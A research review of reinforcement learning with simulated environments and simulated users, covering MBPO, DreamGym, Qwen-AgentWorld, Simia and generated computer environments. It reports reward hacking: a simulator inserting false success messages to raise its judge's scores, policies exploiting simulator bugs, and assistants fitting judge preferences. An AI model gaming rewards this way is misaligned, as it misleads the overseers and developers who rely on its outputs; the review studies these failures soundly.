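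In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) closed most of the gap that the first paper called fundamental. They traced the failures to two details of how MBPO fits its model. First, MBPO predicts the next state and the reward together, and when their numerical scales differ a lot, the model can fit the state at the expense of the reward. On the humanoid task, predicted rewards clustered near zero although many real ones were much higher. Synthetic samples made up 95% of each batch, so the value estimates collapsed too. Second, MBPO predicts the change in the state instead of the new state itself, which made its predictions much more uncertain on these tasks.

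Putting all the targets on the same scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven failed tasks. Neither change was enough alone. The two tasks with a one-legged robot remained unsolved, partly because the model couldn't represent the sudden jumps in a contact sensor's readings. The method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* also failed on the humanoid task until it included the same two changes, so stopping rollouts early does not make up for a flawed model.

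A prompted language model can't have this exact fault, because nobody fits it to states and rewards. Fine-tuning could produce a similar one, since the reward may be a single word at the end of a page of hundreds. Developers can guard against this by testing reward accuracy separately and by comparing the policy with one trained only on the real samples.

### Drift in text simulators

Li and colleagues call it hallucination drift when a text simulator departs from the real environment in unfamiliar states. This drift combines both problems in this section. Suppose a policy searches a simulated shop for discount codes, which no recorded customer did, and the generator invents one. The code is now part of the history, so the generator may treat it as valid at checkout and show a lower total on every later page.

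Keeping the history in the prompt helps the generator stay consistent with earlier steps, and DreamGym's generator uses the history together with similar past trajectories. But this preserves invented facts as well as true ones, so it works best if some of the history is real. SPA, a training method in the survey, has an agent predict states while it acts in the real environment and replaces the false predictions with real observations. This stops the drift but requires access to that environment.

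Retrieval adds facts that the generator may lack. Mei and colleagues added tutorials to the prompt, which kept simulated rollouts useful for up to three steps on desktop tasks, but performance declined beyond that. The WorldMind system compares predictions with real outcomes and stores the rules it learns from failures, such as that an agent must hold a knife before slicing. These rules fill gaps in the generator's knowledge, but only after an agent has tried the action in the real environment.

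A restricted output format gives the generator less room to invent details. The generator can fill in fixed fields, or it can list only what changed, and a program then applies those changes to the previous state and leaves the rest as it was. But the format has to keep enough detail. Li and colleagues cite tests in which short written descriptions of changes worked well for choosing the next action but deteriorated faster than full pages as planning extended further.

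The strictest option is to keep the state in a database. Li and colleagues describe a system that turns every tool call into a database query with conditions that a program can check. Its developers have built more than 1,000 environments this way. An invented discount code would fail at checkout because the database has no record of it. This protects only what the database records, so a simulated customer's mood or patience can still drift.

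## Policies learned from simulated people

No program can compute how a smoker will respond to a coach's message, so developers can check a simulated person only against real people. In the checks made so far, policies have learned something useful from simulated people, but often not much. The benefit depends on whether the simulated person reacts to different actions as real people do, and human-sounding writing is a poor sign that it does.

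### Four health apps

Albers and colleagues tested generated samples on the quit-smoking feedback app and on three other apps for which they had data from real users. They computed policies from samples generated by five openly available language models, three of them versions of Llama, with 500 samples per action.

They tested the policies on simulated users rather than new people. They built these users from the real data, with the observed rewards and transitions, and measured how well each policy did with them over time. The best policy for these users set the upper limit. The worst possible policy set the lower limit in two apps, and random choice set it in the other two.

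| What the app decides | Actions | Real samples | Policies learned from generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which persuasive strategy to use with people preparing to quit smoking | 5 | 2,366 | All beat the worst policy, but none reached the best |
| Which activity to suggest to people preparing to quit | 53, grouped into 14 | 1,710 | All beat random choice, but none reached the best |
| Whether a coach sends feedback | 2 | 2,326 | All beat the worst policy, and one almost matched the best |
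| Which coping challenge to offer for mental well-being | 4 | 5,199 | All beat random choice, but none reached the best |

Even random choice would normally beat the worst policy, so beating it shows little. The near-perfect result in the feedback app, which came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, is also less impressive than it looks, because the best policy sends feedback in 10 of the 12 states. A generator that predicted that feedback always helps would lead to the right choice in those 10.

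The coping app is a harder test. The app can update part of its state without a generator, such as how many challenges of each kind a user has completed. Only the rest, such as how tired the user will be, needs a prediction. The researchers therefore added a baseline policy that uses the first part and ignores all predictions about people. Only samples from Llama 3.3 led to a better policy than this baseline, so with the other four models a developer would have done at least as well without generated samples. In the activities app, which can also update part of its state without a generator, samples from all five models led to better policies than the same kind of baseline.

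These results are only as reliable as the simulated users. The feedback app's real data are sparse, so the policy that counts as best may be wrong in some states. A learned policy that made a better choice in those states would score lower.

### Human predictions as a benchmark

To test whether the remaining errors were specific to language models, the researchers gave students and other recruits the same text the models had received and asked them to predict rewards and next states for 32 combinations of state and action. This produced 76 to 123 samples per action. Policies learned from the best language models' predictions did about as well as those learned from the human predictions, and some did slightly better in the persuasion and coping apps.

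People found the persuasion app especially hard to predict. Their effort predictions were less accurate than always assuming average effort, and their transition predictions were less accurate than treating all next states as equally likely. Only one language model beat these simple rules on that app. People predicted transitions better in the activities and coping apps, where no model matched them.

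Albers and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the gap between imagined and actual behaviour. They expect little improvement from newer models because the best ones already match people. But human prediction isn't an upper limit. The raters knew only a few numbers about each imagined user, and some said afterwards that they would have needed more information. The raters' policies also came from at most a quarter as many samples as the models' policies, so noise may explain some of their errors.

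Newer models have improved at a related task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the results of economics experiments from their preregistered plans. On 862 results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040 squared standard deviations. GPT-5.1's error was 0.030 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.021. The study included no human forecasters, and it concerns average effects, which are easier to predict than one user's next state.

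Even Astra's accuracy might not be enough for the feedback app. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, large enough to obscure the immediate effect of a coach's message in the feedback trial (about 0.03) but not the delayed effect (about 0.14).

A policy depends more on which action has the largest effect than on how large that effect is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. Multiplying each experiment's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments made the error 66% lower than that of always predicting zero. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the effects within an experiment, so a policy that picks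 the action with the largest predicted effect would choose the same action with or without it.

Shao and colleagues also show that a model's predictions can match human results in cases where a prediction of zero would match them too. By a standard test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4's prediction matched the human effect in 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of zero would have matched in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are far more than the 1.6 expected from a model that ignored the treatment, so GPT-4 did respond to it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse in two experiments that told people how widely others shared their views on climate change. It matched the effect on people's intentions on three of four measures, but a prediction of zero would have matched on all four. Real people's beliefs about others moved by 0.35 standard deviations, while those of the simulated people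 moved by only 0.07. A policy trained on these simulated people would learn that giving them such information has almost no effect.

A generator can also simulate a different person for each action, even when the description of the person is the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports this in several families of language models. If the mention of a coach's message led the model to simulate someone who is struggling, for example, the predicted effect of sending the message would partly be a difference between two people. Adding relevant characteristics to the description reduced the problem. The health apps' prompts gave only the few variables in the state, which left the models a lot to fill in.

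### When real samples win

The 40 to 200 real samples per action that beat any number of generated ones also beat the human predictions. The total needed grows with the number of actions. The feedback app has two actions, so it would need 80 to 400 real samples. The activities app has 14, so it would need 560 to 2,800, but its study collected only 1,710 in total. Generated samples are therefore more attractive when an app has many possible actions.

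The comparison somewhat favours the real samples, because the researchers drew them from the same dataset they used as the correct answer. These samples share some of that dataset's random error, which samples from new users would not.

Putting a few real samples in the prompt had different effects in different apps. The researchers tried this with Llama 3.3 on every app except the coping one, whose data they did not have ethical approval to transfer. Transitions became clearly more accurate in the activities and feedback apps and slightly more accurate in the persuasion app. Rewards became more accurate in the persuasion app with more than two examples, but less accurate in the feedback app as the number of examples grew. Individual users' efforts vary widely, so the model may have given too much weight to a few of them.

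The policies did not clearly improve in any of the three apps. In the feedback app, five or ten examples kept the policy near the best one, while other numbers of examples made it worse. Longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning each helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### The user as the transition function

A chatbot has no short list of states. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the conversation so far as the state, o, and the assistant's reply as the action, a. The next state, o′, is the same conversation with the reply and the user's next message added. The user's message is the only part that isn't already fixed, so

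T(o′ | o, a) = the probability that the user answers reply a with the message that completes o′

The user is therefore the transition function, and real users make it very random because they rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A language model playing a user tends to write predictable, cooperative messages, so the assistant is trained on only a small part of the range of conversations it will have with real users.

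Each simulated user also has a goal that the assistant never sees, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. Two language model judges read the goal and the whole conversation, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores.

Every run uses the same judges with the same instructions, the same training algorithm and the same untrained assistant, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, so only the simulator differs. The rewards still start at different levels. The untrained assistant scored 68.5 out of 100 with a role-playing user and 60.9 with a simulator trained on human messages. The role-playing user was more cooperative, which made the job easier, as it did with the simulated customers on τ-bench.

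Suh and colleagues compared four simulators, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest is only instructed to role-play a user and writes every message, including the first. The second starts from a real person's first message and role-plays the rest. The third adds personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos. The fourth also starts from a real first message, but the researchers fine-tuned it to reproduce the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT models. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns.

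### What people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements. They used three language models that had no role in training to check which requirements each reply met. In the table, a win rate of 50% means no preference between the trained and untrained assistants.

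| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, real first message, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People showed no preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-player (95% interval for the share choosing the trained one: 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%), and chose it over the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

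This comparison exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned simulator began with real messages. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 7.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-player. Real first messages alone accounted for 3.0 of those points. People never tried the assistants trained with the better role-players, so the study doesn't show that role-play is useless in general.

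The writing tasks also suited the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its largest advantage over simple role-play was 12.9 points in creative writing, while the differences in mathematics and coding were not statistically significant. Mathematics and coding tasks usually have a correct answer, and training with more realistic simulated users doesn't make a model better at finding it.

A developer with real conversations can also train an assistant without a simulator. Suh and colleagues did this by giving an assistant real conversations up to some user message and having the same judges score its next reply. It met 61.0% of WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which is no clear difference. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant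 trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. That is a small gain for the work of building a simulator, and this alternative wasn't tested with human users either.

### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

A more capable language model was not a significantly better role-player. When newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters replaced the one behind the third simulator, the trained assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help. Assistants trained with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements, although only the step to 32 billion was statistically significant. The larger versions also predicted unseen human messages better. Role-playing simulators aren't trained to predict human messages, so a larger one can write more polished messages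 that are no more like a real user's.

Rewriting the prompt has similar limits. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model simulating a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A terse instruction and real examples changed such statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's parameters closed the gap, but fine-tuning doesn't always close it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained a simulator directly on measures of naturalness, and real conversations still scored much higher on those measures.

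A simulator can seem human on such measures without being useful for training. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of similarity to human messages with the performance of the resulting assistants. Similarity in meaning and message length roughly correlated with better assistants, but similarity in word length and capitalization did not. Another useful sign was whether the simulator ended conversations when people did, but the role-players almost never ended one.

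The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The second fine-tuned simulator in this table learned from later conversations, with different ChatGPT models:

| Assistant trained with | Score with simple role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
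| Role-play with real first messages and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

With the simple role-player, the three trained assistants look almost equally good. A developer who tested them only with that role-player would miss a difference of about ten points that appears with more realistic users. Zhou and colleagues warn that doing well with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play with real first messages also fell further behind at each turn, presumably because it was reaching conversations unlike any in its training.

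Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a practical substitute for trials with people. The tests ranked the assistants in the right order but overstated the gains. Even with the fine-tuned simulated user, the assistant trained with simple role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between them. The same judges supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the assistant may have learned what those judges like, and a more realistic simulated user can't correct for that.

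### Later studies

A partial replication found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuning. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators that began from real first messages. On WildBench, training with a role-playing simulator raised the share of requirements met from 28.8% to 39.8%, and training with a fine-tuned simulator raised it to 40.6%. The gap was 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the matching comparison by Suh and colleagues, where an assistant of the same size reached 37.8% with role-play and 42.9% with fine-tuning. The newer study, which had no human testers, used smaller simulators, a different judge and a reward after every reply, and any of these three differences could explain the smaller gap.

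Naous and colleagues also fine-tuned a simulator to write a private assessment of the assistant, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each message. Using that rating as the reward gave 41.4%, about the same as the 41.1% with a separate judge, and took less than half the computation. On conversations that real users had rated, the simulator's ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.38), though more strongly than those of a role-playing model of the same size (0.24).

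The best evidence that role-play can be enough comes from an assistant that asks questions before it writes a description for an image generator. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started with detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. A language model played a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant's final description recovered. The assistant recovered 27.7% of the missing details before training and 78.2% after when it was allowed one question per detail. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

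Next, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with the assistant's help, in 456 rounds. The trained assistant had not been trained with real people or on human conversations. The description's similarity to the original rose by 0.018 with the untrained assistant and by 0.035 with the trained one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The generated images also improved about twice as much with the trained assistant. People using it answered fewer questions, 2.8 per round compared with 4.9, and finished sooner.

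Role-play probably worked here because the simulated user only had to give correct facts, and the reward depended on known details rather than a judge's general impression of helpfulness. Asked about the colour of a car in the same photograph, a real person would give much the same answer, perhaps in different words. Someone who wants help with a personal statement has no such reference, and their next message depends on their taste and how they feel about the last draft.

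A small test with a household robot agent fits this explanation. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user completed 29 of 50 tasks with that user and 27 with a real one, although the simulated user's answers averaged 30.2 words and the real user's 4.3. The agent needed to know which object the user meant, and a few words were usually enough. Simulation can mislead when the task is to work out someone's taste. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated writers expressed exaggerated preferences, which were easier to infer than real people's, and that results with human participants directly contradicted the simulation.

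Even in the photograph task, the simulator was wrong about when people stop answering. One version of the simulated user answered every question, and another had a random limit on its patience, set before the conversation began. Training with the impatient version brought no clear benefit, even when the assistant was tested with impatient simulated users. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough. A limit that doesn't depend on the questions acts much like a lower discount factor, because it makes later rewards less likely. It can teach an assistant to ask important questions early, but not which questions make people stop. The generator in the push example had the same fault, since it predicted the same chance of losing a user whether or not the app pushed.

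## Agents trained in simulated websites, tools and games

Simulated software allows a clearer test than simulated people do, because a developer can run the trained policy on the real website or game and count the tasks it completes. Since November 2025, several groups have trained agents on web pages, tool responses and search results generated by a language model. Although the generators were imperfect, most of those agents then did better in real environments, and some beat agents trained there.

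An imperfect generator can still be useful for training, because wrong details such as product names or page layouts don't matter if better actions still usually earn more reward. A generator can also provide things the real environment lacks, such as an endless supply of tasks, explanations of what went wrong and servers that never crash. How strongly the successful studies support these arguments depends on what they compared.

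### How DreamGym works

DreamGym's generator works with short text descriptions instead of raw pages. For a shop, Chen and colleagues reduce the HTML to a list of products and buttons. They convert real pages the same way, so the policy gets the same kind of input in the real and simulated environments.

The generator is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. For each step recorded in the real environment, a stronger language model writes an explanation of why the action led to the next state. The researchers then fine-tune the generator to write the explanation and then the next state.

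After each action by the policy, DreamGym prompts the generator with the task, the history so far, and the stored steps whose state and action are closest in meaning to the current ones. The generator produces written reasoning about what the action would do, then the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the task has just been completed and 0 otherwise. The store starts with real steps, but DreamGym keeps adding generated ones, so later prompts may include steps that the generator invented.

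The generator also writes new tasks. The policy attempts each task n times, and DreamGym measures how much the rewards r vary around their average r̄:

(1/n) Σ (r − r̄)²

With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of a task's rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The variance is zero for tasks that the policy always or never completes, and highest when half the attempts succeed. The generator writes harder variations of the tasks with the highest variance, and a limit on the share of generated tasks keeps the original ones in use.

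This selection matters because the training algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If a policy succeeds 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, compared with 94% at a success rate of 30%.

### DreamGym's results and its real data

Chen and colleagues trained three small models from 2024, each with two reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO and PPO), which gives six comparisons per environment. WebShop is a simulated shop, ALFWorld is the text game about household tasks, and WebArena consists of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The table averages the published success rates:

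| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 20,000 real steps | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on 80,000 real steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

DreamGym roughly matched real training on WebShop, where it scored higher in two of six comparisons, but it scored lower in all six on ALFWorld. The paper describes it as on par with real training on both. On ALFWorld it also did no better than imitation, although a single poor run accounts for most of that shortfall.

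On WebArena, DreamGym won all six comparisons, with success rates of 9.1% to 14.5% in the paper's table. The text gives rates above 30% for every model, which is probably a slip. The abstract has DreamGym beating all the baselines by over 30%, and this is correct as a relative improvement, since the smallest gain over the best baseline is from 7.3% to 10.0%. On average, agents trained with DreamGym solved about nine more of the 165 test tasks than agents trained in the real environment.

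The paper's table also lists DreamGym's real data as zero, but this counts only the steps used to train the policy. It omits the real trajectories used to train the generator: 4,800 for WebArena, 3,600 for WebShop and 5,200 for ALFWorld. At the paper's estimate of roughly ten steps per trajectory, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, about half as many as the real-environment baseline used. The WebArena trajectories include successful runs by the best agents on a public leaderboard, so the generator learned from solutions far beyond the ability of the policies it trained.

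DreamGym can still reduce the amount of real data needed. A WebShop policy trained on the generator's output reached a success rate above 50% when the generator had only 10,000 real steps to learn from. The real trajectories can also come from agents that others have already run.

DreamGym's lead on WebArena is weaker evidence of the quality of its generated steps than it seems. The researchers could keep only four WebArena servers running, which allowed four attempts at a time, and they had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some attempts failed to execute, and WebArena's checker misjudged some tasks, but the researchers left these faults in the baseline's training data. A developer with the same servers would benefit from DreamGym, which needed a third to a fifth of the training time, but a well-run WebArena might have trained better policies than either DreamGym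 or the baseline did.

The policies in DreamGym also had more tasks to practise on. Without task generation, success fell from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena and from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop. The 13.3% matches the result for the smallest model trained with GRPO, and training that model with GRPO in the real environment also reached 7.3%. DreamGym's lead over real training on WebArena therefore seems to disappear without the extra tasks. Removing the written reasoning had a similar effect, cutting success to 7.3% on WebArena and 55.8% on WebShop. Removing the retrieval of similar steps cut it to 9.7% and 59.2%.

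### Whether a more faithful generator trains a better policy

Chen and colleagues argue that a generator needn't reproduce the environment faithfully, although their theorem, as shown earlier, assumes that it does. The best evidence on whether faithfulness matters comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which the Qwen team published in June 2026. The team trained two generators specifically to imitate environments, using more than 10 million real trajectories from terminals, software projects, web search, tool services, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The larger generator has 397 billion parameters.

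The team first trained the model to continue the real trajectories, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. They then fine-tuned it on 7,094 examples with written reasoning. Finally, reinforcement learning on 92,308 examples rewarded it for fidelity. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checked whether the prediction was correct. The judge's scores counted nine times as much as the program's checks.

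The generator learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases to its predictions that raised their scores, such as statements that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. This is reward hacking by the generator instead of the policy, and it is particularly harmful because an agent trained on false success messages learns to treat failed actions as successful. The team responded by using the program's checks as an anchor, requiring exact matches where only one answer could be right, and showing the judge only the prediction.

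Fidelity training made the generator more useful. The team had it simulate 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that was not in its training data, and trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on them. The policy's score rose from 47.9 to 55.0 on one test of real assistant tasks and from 65.4 to 69.7 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, simulated the tasks instead, the scores were 47.8 and 66.7. The two generators are different models, so fidelity training may not account for the whole difference.

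Even the specialised generator helped little when it lacked information about the environment. Training with it lowered success from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon, a test of work across 32 applications. It raised success from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark, which has 127 tasks involving file systems, databases and similar services. The team then added a description of the hidden state to each prompt, such as what the database contained and who had permission to change it. They also scripted difficulties, including occasional errors and results split across several pages. With these changes, success rose to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark.

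The new prompts added accurate facts and useful difficulties at the same time, so the experiment can't show which addition helped. The facts came from successful runs by stronger agents in real tool environments. The paper nevertheless attributes the improvement to the ability to control the simulation.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the facts matter a great deal, because a generator cannot work out by reasoning which products a shop stocks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the consistency ratio explained earlier was only 0.56 in WebShop, where the generator had to invent search results. It rose to nearly 1 when the rollouts started from real search results.

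Prompting alone led to far more errors than fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 64.7% of ALFWorld steps exactly with no examples in the prompt and 77.0% with three, while the fine-tuned generator was almost always right. In WebShop, adding the examples lowered Claude's accuracy from 58.8% to 56.7%.

A generator's results also depend on which agents supplied its training trajectories. In a game of science experiments, the researchers fine-tuned one generator on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. The consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, was 0.49 with the first generator and 0.81 with the second. The average ratio for the four agents that supplied the data did not rise.

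### When simulated training beats real training

Simia, the system that Li and colleagues built around o4-mini, produced the most surprising result. The test was OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. A 7-billion-parameter policy practised on tasks that need one application, and the researchers tested it on tasks that need two or three:

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
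|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then practice with o4-mini as the software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The scores in the paper are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the lead over real practice is about two tasks in the first column and three in the second, which could be due to chance.

If the lead is real, better feedback may explain it. When an action fails, the real software returns a short, fixed message. In the researchers' example, o4-mini instead explains that the proposed time overlaps with a lunch break, and the policy corrects its next attempt. The policy coped with the short messages in the test, so it hadn't come to depend on the longer ones.

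The improvement may have other explanations. The prompt for the office tasks includes the data for each task, although the paper presents Simia as working without access to the environment's data. The simulated messages could therefore reveal things that the policy would normally have to look up. o4-mini also decided whether each task was complete, and a lenient judge gives a weak policy more successes to learn from. Finally, o4-mini is much better at these tasks than the policy, scoring 86.3% and 70.9%, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model.

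*Qwen-AgentWorld* claims that simulated training can surpass real training. The evidence is a comparison on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with facts from the web. The team trained two copies of the same 35-billion-parameter model for 60 updates, one with a live search engine and the other with a simulated one. The score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the table's cells, rose from 34.0 to 45.6 with live search and to 50.3 with simulated search.

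The simulated search engine was deliberately different from a real one. It covered 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029, so the policy couldn't answer from memory or mistake simulated facts for real ones. The generator was instructed to leave full answers out of the short summaries in the search results, so the policy had to open pages to find them. During training, the number of pages it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0. With live search, the number fell to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information.

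A task that requires a complete table probably rewards opening more pages. The result therefore shows that training in an environment designed to teach a useful habit can work better than training in an ordinary one when the test rewards that habit. It doesn't show that generated search results are better training material than real ones. A live search engine with shortened summaries might have taught the same habit, but the team didn't test one.

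These studies suggest how an inaccurate simulator can still help. Extra tasks, fuller error messages and reliable servers give the policy more to learn from, and they do little harm as long as the better action still earns more reward. The shortened summaries introduce a riskier bias because they change which action is better. They make opening a page seem more valuable than it usually is on the real web, much as the generator in the push example made pushing seem better than it was. Here the error happened to correct a policy that opened too few pages for the test, but opening more pages would waste time on quick factual questions.

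### What the comparisons hold equal

All four studies compared policies that started from the same model, but they differed in what else they held equal:

| Study | Tasks | Amount of training | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (DreamGym) | Extra tasks in the simulator | Less time in the simulator on WebArena | Faulty real servers on WebArena |
| Li and colleagues (Simia) | Same office tasks | Same number of updates | Feedback, and task data in the simulator's prompt |
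| *Qwen-AgentWorld* (search) | Fictional tasks in the simulator | 60 updates each | Answers left out of simulated summaries |
| *From Word to World* | Same environment | 1,000 trajectories each | The generator judged its own successes |

None of them equalises total compute, including the compute used to build the generator. For the office tasks, the simulated software almost certainly takes more compute to run than the real software, because every response requires a call to a large language model.

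*From Word to World* makes the fairest comparison. It used one policy to collect 1,000 successful trajectories in the real environment and 1,000 in the generator, then trained new policies to imitate each set in the same way. In the science game, the two sets worked equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In WebShop, the two sets worked about equally well.

This is good evidence that generated trajectories can replace real ones, but the generator had itself learned from 40,000 real trajectories in the science game and 70,000 in WebShop. The new policies also only imitated a fixed set of trajectories and never trained against the generator, so they could not learn to exploit its mistakes, as a policy can over hundreds of updates.

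Simia also compared imitation learning on equal numbers of real and synthetic trajectories. The synthetic ones worked about as well on two benchmarks and better on a third, which covers airline and retail customer service. But GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote both the agent's actions and the environment's responses in the synthetic trajectories, so the advantage may come from better demonstrations rather than from more useful environment responses.

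A developer with many real trajectories can also use them without a simulator. The Qwen team trained the 35-billion-parameter policy itself to predict the next observation in real trajectories, with no simulated tasks. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, which was most of the improvement that simulated search had brought. To justify building a simulator, a study would need to show that it works better than this simpler use of the same data.

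### Environments written as code

A language model can also write the environment as a program. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that running code is more reproducible than free-form prediction and enforces rules more strictly. In the simple design of *Agent World Model* (2026), a database holds the state, a set of tools defines the possible actions and carries out the transitions, and a checking program computes the reward. If an action should change six records, the program changes all six every time, which language models rarely managed in EnvSimBench.

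Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, extend the idea to a whole personal computer. Their system, WildAWM, uses the open model GLM-5.2 to invent a person and plan that person's activities day by day. The model then writes programs that fill the computer with the resulting messages, orders and files. The computer also has eight simulated services and copies of 15 real websites. The researchers keep a day's state only if running that day's program twice gives the same result.

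In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's video wall. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, compare a stock list with a parts list, and put the right model in an online shopping cart. Two models have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs. It then writes a note and messages a colleague. Four scripts check the results, and the task counts as complete only if all four pass.

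An error in such a script would corrupt the reward, so each task has to pass five tests. Different agents attempt it six times, three of them with hints, and:

- the scripts and two kinds of language model judge must agree on all six attempts;
- the scripts must fail when nobody has done anything;
- at least one attempt must succeed;
- at least one attempt without hints must fail;
- a judge must keep to its verdict after being told that the opposite is true.

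About half of the proposed tasks are accepted, after repeated revisions. Writing and revising one accepted task takes an average of 70 million input tokens, so this method moves much of the computation from training to building tasks. It produced 341 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of them.

The researchers trained two models on these tasks and tested them on eight outside benchmarks. The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved on all eight, and its average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4. Its WebArena score rose from 53.5% to 67.3%. The smaller model's average rose from 21.8 to 30.0.

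Part of the improvement came from training the models to imitate 100 trajectories from GLM-5.2 before reinforcement learning. Without this step, the larger model's average reached only 48.1. On the quarter of tasks that leading models most often fail, training brought no clear gain. The reward also included up to 0.1 for passing some of the checks, and removing this partial credit lowered the average to 51.2. Denser feedback therefore doesn't require a language model to simulate the environment.

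The study doesn't compare its method with training in real environments, so it can't show whether the generated computers are as good as real ones. It does show how much damage faulty checks can do. The researchers made training sets that each left out one of the five tests, and trained the smaller model to imitate the trajectories. With all five tests, the model's average on three outside benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 35.3. Without the requirement that the scripts and judges agree, the average was 28.8, slightly lower than before training. On individual benchmarks, leaving out a test sometimes raised the score.

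Errors in a simulator's code are consistent, which can make them easier both to exploit and to correct. Suppose a generated shop program applies a discount again each time a customer enters the same code. A policy that tries this always gets a lower price, so it can learn the trick quickly. A language model simulating the shop might allow it only occasionally. But a developer who notices the fault in the program can find the line, correct it and rerun the same attempt to confirm that the trick no longer works.

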